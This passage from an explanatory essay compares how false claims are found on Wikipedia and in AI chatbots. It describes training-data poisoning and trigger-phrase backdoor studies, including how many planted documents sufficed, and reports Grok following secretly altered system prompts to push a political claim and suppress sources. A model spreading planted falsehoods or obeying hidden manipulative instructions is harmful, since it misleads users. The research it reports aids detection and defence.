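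An AI-written paragraph that cites a real book is harder to catch. Suppose a chatbot writes a history of the Kelmouth bridge and cites a real local history for a date that the book doesn't contain. A patroller will see a footnote to a book that exists, and only somebody who gets the book and checks the cited page will find that it doesn't support the date. Zhemao's articles also cited real books for claims that weren't in them, and it took ten years for somebody to check enough of her footnotes to uncover the hoax.

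Kumar and colleagues' experiment suggests that AI-written hoaxes could also fool readers easily, since people trusted long articles with many links, which a language model can readily produce. The signs their program relied on, such as a creator with no earlier edits or a subject that no other article mentions, don't depend on the quality of the prose and should still be useful. But these signs identify suspicious new articles and would do less to expose an experienced editor who adds AI-written sentences to an existing page.

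Unlike chatbot users, Wikipedia editors who discover an invented reference can open a list of everything else the same account has added and check it, as they did with Zhemao. This is laborious, because a person can paste in text much faster than anyone else can check its sources.

The volume of automatically produced text is also a problem on smaller editions of Wikipedia, and it predates ChatGPT. A bot written by the linguist Sverker Johansson has created huge numbers of articles in Swedish and in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines. Pew Research Center reports that the Cebuano edition had 6.1 million articles at the start of 2025, more than any edition except English, but has relatively few active users. Very few people are therefore available to find errors in these articles, though the articles aren't necessarily inaccurate, and a simple program is less likely than a chatbot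 to invent a person.

### Whether Wikipedia is losing readers, and why

All these defences except the filters and bots need people, and many people now get Wikipedia's information without visiting the site. Estimates of how far readership has fallen vary with the source and the measure used.

Movement Insights, a data team at the Wikimedia Foundation, counts monthly page views across all Wikimedia projects. The monthly average rose from 16.8 billion in the year to June 2022 to 19.4 billion in the year to June 2024, then fell to 18.0 billion the following year, still 7 percent above the 2022 figure. However, the count excludes only bots that identify themselves, so programs that pose as human readers could hide a fall in human reading. The Foundation's separate estimate that human page views fell by about 8 percent during part of 2025 is therefore a better guide to human reading, though it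 covers a shorter period.

Outside estimates show a steeper fall. Christophe Henner's *Wikipedia at 25: A Wake-Up Call* (2026), an essay by a former chair of the Foundation's board, cites an estimate by the analytics company Similarweb that monthly visits fell by 23 percent between 2022 and 2025. Henner, who used Anthropic's Claude to help write the essay, also calculates that annual page views, excluding known bots, fell by 9 percent between 2016 and 2025, from 194 billion to 177 billion. Part of the fall in page views may not be real. According to notes in the Movement Insights series, Wikimedia's statistics for 2016 didn't separate disguised bots from people, so the 2016 total probably includes some traffic that the 2025 total leaves out.

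The best argument that AI reduced Wikipedia's human traffic comes from how people reach the site. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that search engines sent 48 percent of this traffic in 2022 but 36 percent in 2025, and that visits from Google fell by 22 percent, accounting for nearly all of the decline in human traffic. These figures don't fit together well, because if only search traffic had changed, it would have had to fall by about 39 percent to lower its share that much. Another analysis they cite attributes 96 percent of the loss to search.

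AI summaries may explain only some of the lost visits, even if search accounts for nearly all of them. Google has shown facts from Wikipedia directly in its results since 2012, long before it added AI summaries, and some people may be searching less. In its draft plan for 2026–27, the Wikimedia Foundation calls the fall in search traffic a "structural decline" that affects publishers across the internet.

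Henner doubts that AI is the main cause. He thinks younger people have moved from reading articles to scrolling through short items on their phones, and he calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". His figures on new accounts partly support this. Monthly registrations fell from 317,000 in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, and the decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But AI could still have had a large effect on reading, which registrations don't measure. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare articles whose subjects trigger AI summaries with similar articles whose subjects don't.

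### Whether fewer readers would mean slower repairs

The number of edits hasn't fallen along with the number of readers. By Henner's count, there were 37 percent more edits in 2025 than in 2016, but 36 percent fewer registrations. He concludes that fewer volunteers are doing more of the work. That may be true, but these figures don't prove it, because bots make many of the edits and a count of new accounts doesn't measure how many experienced editors remain. The Foundation's draft plan repeats volunteers' warnings that Wikipedia isn't replacing its most active administrators, and others with special editing powers, as fast as it needs to.

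Losing readers could slow repairs in two ways. Fewer people would see each error, and over time fewer would become editors, because Wikipedia's editors come from its readers, who typically start editing when they notice a mistake or a gap. The Foundation warned of the second effect when it reported the fall in human traffic: "With fewer visits to Wikipedia, fewer volunteers may grow and enrich the content" (quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*).

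The Foundation's draft plan estimates that Wikipedia has about 1.5 billion readers a month and 273,000 editors, or roughly two editors for every 10,000 readers. If that ratio stayed the same, a 23 percent fall in readers would eventually reduce the number of editors by 23 percent too. The ratio may change, though, because the people who leave are probably not typical readers. Someone who wants a single fact and is happy with an AI summary was perhaps never likely to edit, while enthusiasts who read whole articles may keep coming. However, someone who looks up a date they half remember is well placed to notice if it's wrong.

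The two large studies of repair can't show whether any of this has happened, because both predate ChatGPT by years. They give only weak reasons to expect errors to last longer when fewer people read an article. Kumar and colleagues found that hoaxes with more daily views tended not to last as long, but the correlation was small (−0.23). Priedhorsky and colleagues found that popular articles don't attract more edits. A better test would compare articles that have lost many readers since 2022 with articles that have lost few, and measure whether the same kinds of error now last longer in the first group.

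The comparison of the Croatian and Serbian editions also suggests that the number of readers matters less than what editors do. About 4 million devices visited each edition in an average month from 2016. The Serbian edition had 318 active editors and the Croatian one had 181. In the Croatian edition, a few administrators could overrule the other editors, and having millions of readers did not prevent this.

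A moderate loss of readers may make little difference to the detection of crude vandalism, since bots and patrollers catch most of it before many people see it. The risk is greater for plausible errors on obscure subjects, which are often found by an outsider with an unusual reason to care. Yifan grew suspicious because he could open the footnotes and compare the Chinese article with the Russian one. A novelist who asks a chatbot about medieval Russian mining may get a short, confidently worded summary of the Chinese article and never see the footnote about automated machinery.

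## How manipulation of AI answers is found

Wikipedia's public edit history doesn't guarantee that manipulation is found quickly. Zhemao's hoaxes lasted ten years there. The workings of chatbots are mostly not public, which might let manipulated AI answers go undetected for longer, but it may not always delay their discovery.

Nobody appears to have measured, for a large set of manipulated AI answers, how long the manipulation took to detect. The evidence comes from audits, a few incidents and researchers who planted falsehoods themselves.

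### Four kinds of opacity

Chatbots have no public log of changes. A company can replace the model, adjust a filter or rewrite the system prompt without telling anyone. If Owen discovers in October that a chatbot gives the wrong date for the Kelmouth bridge, he can't find out when the error began unless somebody saved the chatbot's earlier answers. People can still notice that the date is wrong, but it's hard to trace who caused the error and how many people saw it.

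Chatbots also answer in private, and different users get different answers. In *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues point out that a false claim on social media attracts fact-checkers as it spreads, whereas nobody else sees what a chatbot tells one user. They also warn that many variants of a falsehood, each reaching a few people, could together reach as many as one viral post without any variant becoming prominent enough to check. Answers can also vary by language. A study in *Nature*, which NPR described in August 2026, found that models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. Someone who tested a chatbot only in English would miss the difference.

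When a model answers from its weights, the answer carries no record of the text that produced it, so even a developer with the complete training data can't simply look up which documents made the model answer 1878 instead of 1887. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released a tool that finds word-for-word matches between its open models' answers and their training text, but a match doesn't prove that the passage caused the answer. Outsiders can't search for such matches for most leading models, because the companies don't release the training data.

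An operator can add a sentence to the system prompt telling the chatbot to avoid a subject or favour one side, and it takes effect at once for everybody. Most users can't see the system prompt, and the answers may look ordinary.

A product can be opaque in one of these ways and open in another. Some companies publish their system prompts but not their training data, and the chatbot Grok answers some questions in public on the social network X. These differences help show which kind of opacity matters in a particular case.

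### False text in the training data

In a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues tested data poisoning, the planting of text in training data so that a model learns something false or harmful. They replaced part of a training dataset with medical misinformation written by an AI model. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team is based, corrupting 0.001 percent of the data made the resulting models significantly more dangerous. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8 percent. The models' scores on standard tests didn't change.

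The unchanged scores matter more for detection than the modest increase. Standard medical tests consist of a fixed set of questions about a broad subject, and a model can learn a falsehood about one treatment without getting any of them wrong. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports a similar result for a different method, in which researchers directly altered 1.1 percent of a model's weights to insert 1,025 false biomedical facts. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Only someone with access to the weights could do this, such as an employee or a person who distributes an altered copy of a freely available model.

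Alber and colleagues also built a program that compares a model's answers with a structured database of medical knowledge. It caught 91.9 percent of the harmful content, and 81.3 percent of what it flagged was harmful. In ordinary use, where harmful answers are presumably much rarer than in the experiment, a larger share of the flagged answers would be harmless. The method also needs a trusted database on the subject, which mostly doesn't exist for local bridges.

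Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many planted documents an attacker needs to manipulate a model. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), with 100, 250 or 500 documents planted in the training data. The documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 100 documents weren't enough but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

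A hidden trigger is among the hardest kinds of manipulation to detect, because someone who doesn't know the phrase can test the model at length and see nothing wrong. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, the planted documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and presumably no clean document contradicted them about what should follow it. A false date for a famous event, however, would be contradicted by thousands of documents with the correct date. Their result may therefore apply more to obscure subjects, where little else in the training data contradicts a planted claim. They also didn't test whether the effect survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and further training on clean text weakened a similar effect in another of their experiments.

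Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, examined these obstacles by simulating the planting of text in the comment sections of web pages, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the pages through filters like those developers use. Comment sections appeared on 3.4 percent of pages, 71.9 percent of the planted comments survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those survived the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is therefore 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055, or about 0.13 percent. At that rate, placing 250 documents would take nearly 190,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automation, though a campaign of that size would leave many public traces.

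Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, this rewriting removed planted nonsense but kept about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

Later training weakened the effect. Graf and colleagues planted text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then trained the models further on clean conversations. The smallest model kept about 40 percent of the planted preference, while one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15 percent. If this trend continues, the much larger models behind today's chatbots might keep very little, but the tested models are too small to extrapolate that far safely.

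Attackers could also tamper with AI training data by editing Wikipedia, since a false edit can remain in a developer's copy even if volunteers soon undo it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the Wikipedia text in training data.

A test can miss the damage even when it covers the right subject. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They tested the models with direct questions and with a game, in which a fixed procedure asked a model yes-or-no questions and used the replies to pick a capital from eight cities. After 1,000 false statements per country, the models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8 percent of direct tests. In the game, false choices were only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common than with models trained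 on true statements.

The opposite mismatch, in which a model prefers the true capital when asked directly but chooses the false one in a game, is more worrying for auditors because only asking for the capital would not reveal it. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when asked directly. Those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

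Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson, when 183 people had faced legal action of some kind and police had charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the false posts produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. These claims often left out the inflated number, so a fact-checker searching for "183" would have missed them.

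In all these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted it. No one seems to have publicly confirmed a case of someone deliberately planting a false fact in a leading chatbot's training data, so there is no real-world example of how long detection takes. Such attacks may be rare, or they may happen without anyone being able to prove it. Outsiders have no good way to tell which, because answers can't be traced to training text.

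### False pages that chatbots retrieve

A chatbot that searches the web can repeat a false page soon after it appears. This kind of manipulation is easier to investigate because the page is public and the chatbot often links to it. In 2024 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked chatbots about "Greg Robertson", a supposed Secret Service agent said to have found a wiretap at Donald Trump's home. Several repeated the story as fact, and their links showed the auditors that it came from FlagStaffPost.com and HoustonPost.org, which looked like local American newspapers but belonged to the Russian disinformation network that had invented the story.

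The pro-Russian Pravda network is a much larger operation. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. NewsGuard, which dates the network to April 2022, believes that it aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers. The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024. In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated the network's claims about a third of the time. Without a record of old answers, nobody can say when a chatbot first repeated one of these claims, so the delay before discovery could be anything from a few weeks to almost three years. There was also no single repair, because each company has to deal with the network in its own product.

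NewsGuard's broader audit in August 2025 also found that chatbots repeated false claims in 35 percent of answers, up from 18 percent a year earlier. The rate rose partly because the chatbots had stopped declining to answer. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that they responded to every prompt, and that web search had improved some answers but made them more likely to spread falsehoods during breaking news. The chatbots also sometimes mistook Russian imitations of long-established publications for the real ones.

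These rates don't describe ordinary use. NewsGuard chose known falsehoods and wrote some of its prompts as a propagandist might. It also sells its ratings, so it benefits from concern about unreliable sources. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much smaller problem when they asked four chatbots about Russian disinformation. Only 5 percent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. They attribute these answers to gaps in reliable coverage (data voids), which leave a chatbot with little besides Pravda to cite, rather than to successful manipulation.

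A manipulator can find or invent a subject that nobody else has written about. The BBC journalist Thomas Germain did this in February 2026, when he published an article on his own website that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists and cited a South Dakota championship he had made up. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the article took him 20 minutes to write and that within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating its claims, while Anthropic's Claude was not. No reliable page contradicted him because nobody else had published such a ranking.

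Germain revealed the hoax himself, so the test shows how quickly a falsehood can get into AI answers but not how long it would have lasted. Google later amended its spam policy to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. According to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*, the company says this only clarified rules it was already enforcing, which would mean those rules had failed to stop Germain.

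Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and other researchers have measured how much reliable coverage helps AI models reject false narratives. In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that models in the study rejected 93 percent of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, and 76 percent of the others. Part of the gap may arise because fact-checkers choose prominent stories that other reliable sources also cover. Still, it suggests that a public correction can fix AI answers without any action by the companies. But in August 2026, chatbots went on repeating claims that Full Fact had already debunked, so this doesn't always work.

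### Hidden instructions to Grok

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly when people tag it under a post on X. According to xAI, somebody changed the system prompt for these replies without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, instructing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users of X noticed the same day. xAI corrected the prompt and acknowledged the change on 15 May, without naming the person responsible. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor answers around the clock.

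This is the shortest delay of any case here, even though the system prompt was secret. One reason is that the manipulation was clumsy, and readers didn't need to know anything about South Africa to find it odd that Grok brought it up in a conversation about baseball. Grok's replies were also public, so users could compare them and see that the problem wasn't limited to one conversation. If the same instruction had affected only private answers to people who asked about South African farms, many of them might have thought the chatbot normally answered that way.

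A less obvious change to Grok three months earlier supports this reading. An instruction in its system prompt told it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The resulting answers weren't absurd, and a missing source is hard to notice. Users found the instruction in the reasoning that Grok displayed. If they had seen only the answers, the manipulation might have gone unnoticed for much longer. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it.

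### Evidence that chatbots resist falsehoods better than search engines

In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard tested how chatbots answer questions about state propaganda and found that they did rather well, which counts against the idea that opacity makes AI answers easy to manipulate. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes the method. The researchers took 15 false narratives that China, Iran or Russia had recently spread and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the falsehood was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

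The chatbots clearly debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time. By Abu-Fadel's count, they failed to challenge it at all in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7 percent. A page of search results counted as a failure if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, and 18 of 120 pages, or 15 percent, failed. The researchers also collected 62 AI summaries from the top of search results. Most debunked the falsehood, but they failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries were mostly right, while Microsoft Bing's mostly failed.

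The standard for search engines was generous, since a page passed if it contained one relevant link that didn't repeat the falsehood, even if a user would probably have clicked a different one. On the other hand, roughly 33 chatbot answers fell between a clear debunking and a complete failure, and some of these could easily mislead a hurried reader. Meta AI, for example, said the magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. The magazine had published no such story, and the claim came from a video impersonating it. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't confirm the figure.

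The test has other limits. The search total includes Yandex, a Russian search engine, which may have made search look worse. The test covered only fifteen narratives, and NewsGuard had written a fact-check of each one. Wack's results suggest that models do worse on falsehoods nobody has checked. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed answers still contained useful context and links.

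Even so, this is good evidence that chatbots with web access aren't especially vulnerable to well-known propaganda, and it weighs against the more alarming interpretation of the Pravda network. AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a report by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, which found state-aligned propaganda in 57 percent of AI responses about global conflicts. But NPR found that AI answers mostly cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them. An answer can also cite such a site to reject its claims.

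Chatbots can help people find falsehoods in other sources too. When the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised for him the only debunking of some conspiracy theories, which was in Turkish. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, because the second answer is usually better. A follow-up question to the same chatbot can therefore be a useful check if it makes the chatbot check outside sources again, but a poor one if the chatbot merely repeats itself.

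NPR's test measured how often chatbots repeat planted falsehoods, but not how long they continue to do so. A chatbot could reject 93 percent of planted claims and still repeat the other 7 percent for months. The test also did not compare chatbots with Wikipedia.

### How long until somebody reports a false answer

A simple model helps separate the effects of opacity and trust. Suppose a false claim appears in a share *q* of a chatbot's answers to some question, and each person who sees it reports it with probability *r*. Each answer then leads to a report with probability *qr*, so the first report comes after 1/(*qr*) answers on average. All the numbers in the table are invented.

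| Situation | *q* | *r* | Answers until first report | False answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer for everyone, wary readers | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Answers vary, wary readers | 0.05 | 0.001 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| Same answer for everyone, trusting readers | 1 | 0.0002 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Answers vary, trusting readers | 0.05 | 0.0002 | 100,000 | 5,000 |

With these numbers, variation between answers makes the wait for the first report 20 times longer, because just one answer in 20 is false. Greater trust makes it five times longer, so together they make it 100 times longer. But the last column depends only on *r*. In this model, variation doesn't change how many people see the falsehood before the first report, while greater trust increases that number because readers are less likely to report it.

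The wait in days depends on how often people ask the question. If they ask it 10,000 times a day, 1,000 answers take less than three hours and 100,000 take ten days. If only ten people a day ask about the Kelmouth bridge, 1,000 answers take 100 days and 100,000 take about 27 years. The company would replace the model long before 27 years had passed, perhaps with one that had learned the same wrong date. These waits are averages, and there is a 37 percent chance that nobody has reported the error by the end of the average wait.

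Trust affects *r*, the share of readers who report an error, but so do readers' ability to check an answer they doubt and their willingness to report it. If 2 percent of readers doubt the date, a quarter of those manage to check it, and a fifth of those report it, *r* is 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.001. If greater trust reduces the doubters to 0.4 percent, *r* falls to 0.0002. It also falls to 0.0002 if 2 percent still doubt the date but only one in 20 of them can find a source to check it against. A low reporting rate therefore doesn't prove that people trust chatbots too much, since a lack of links could also cause it.

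No study has measured *r* for chatbots or for Wikipedia. The experiments in which people rated texts suggest that a chat format makes false claims somewhat more believable, but they can't show how much less likely people would be to report those claims. The model also leaves out people who look for errors on purpose, such as Wikipedia's patrollers and the staff who monitor a company's chatbot.

Chatbot users' reports go only to the company, so 50 people could report the same falsehood without knowing about one another, and the public would still not know about it. If the company investigates only after five similar reports, the expected wait for an investigation is five times as long as if it investigated after the first.

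### Published system prompts, source links and outside audits

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began publishing Grok's after the incident in May 2025. Anyone can compare versions and look for a suspicious instruction, much as a Wikipedia editor checks an edit history. But outsiders have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and other hidden text can still reach the model. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and critics pointed to a line in its published prompt that told it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI later blamed an update to separate code, live for 16 hours, that had given Grok other instructions. Published prompts also can't reveal a falsehood that the model learned in training.

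Source links help most when a chatbot has retrieved a false page, as in NewsGuard's 2024 audit, and less when the link is wrong. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that the AI tools in the Tow Center's test often failed to identify news articles from extracts, even though the researchers chose only extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. More recently, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited pages didn't support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews. NPR reports that a small fraction of the unsupported cases contained invented claims and the rest lacked citations.

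The links are useful even though few users open them. In the invented example above, one reader in 1,000 was enough to produce a report after 1,000 answers. Journalists and researchers can also use the links to trace a falsehood to its origin and publish what they find.

Outside auditors can find manipulation even when ordinary users don't become suspicious, because they already know that the claim is false and can ask the same question repeatedly. If a falsehood appears in 5 percent of answers, asking once has a 5 percent chance of revealing it, asking 20 times has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰), and asking 59 times has about a 95 percent chance. NPR collected 180 answers, one per chatbot for each question, so its test would usually have missed a falsehood that appeared this rarely. Full Fact asked the same questions every day for ten weeks, which works better when answers vary. A public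 archive of such answers would also show roughly when a chatbot changed, which the companies don't disclose.

Audits can lead to quick repairs, though perhaps narrow ones. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google updated some of its answers. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether answers to similar questions improved. Auditors could test this by keeping some of their questions secret and asking them later. They would need to ask for summaries and advice as well as single facts, since Tian and Rizoiu's models could answer a direct question correctly and still rely on the falsehood in other responses.

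The main weakness of audits is that somebody has to choose the questions. NewsGuard looks for falsehoods that are already circulating, and medical researchers test medical claims. Auditors are unlikely to check for a false statement about a small company, a local official or the Kelmouth bridge, and few other sources would contradict it.
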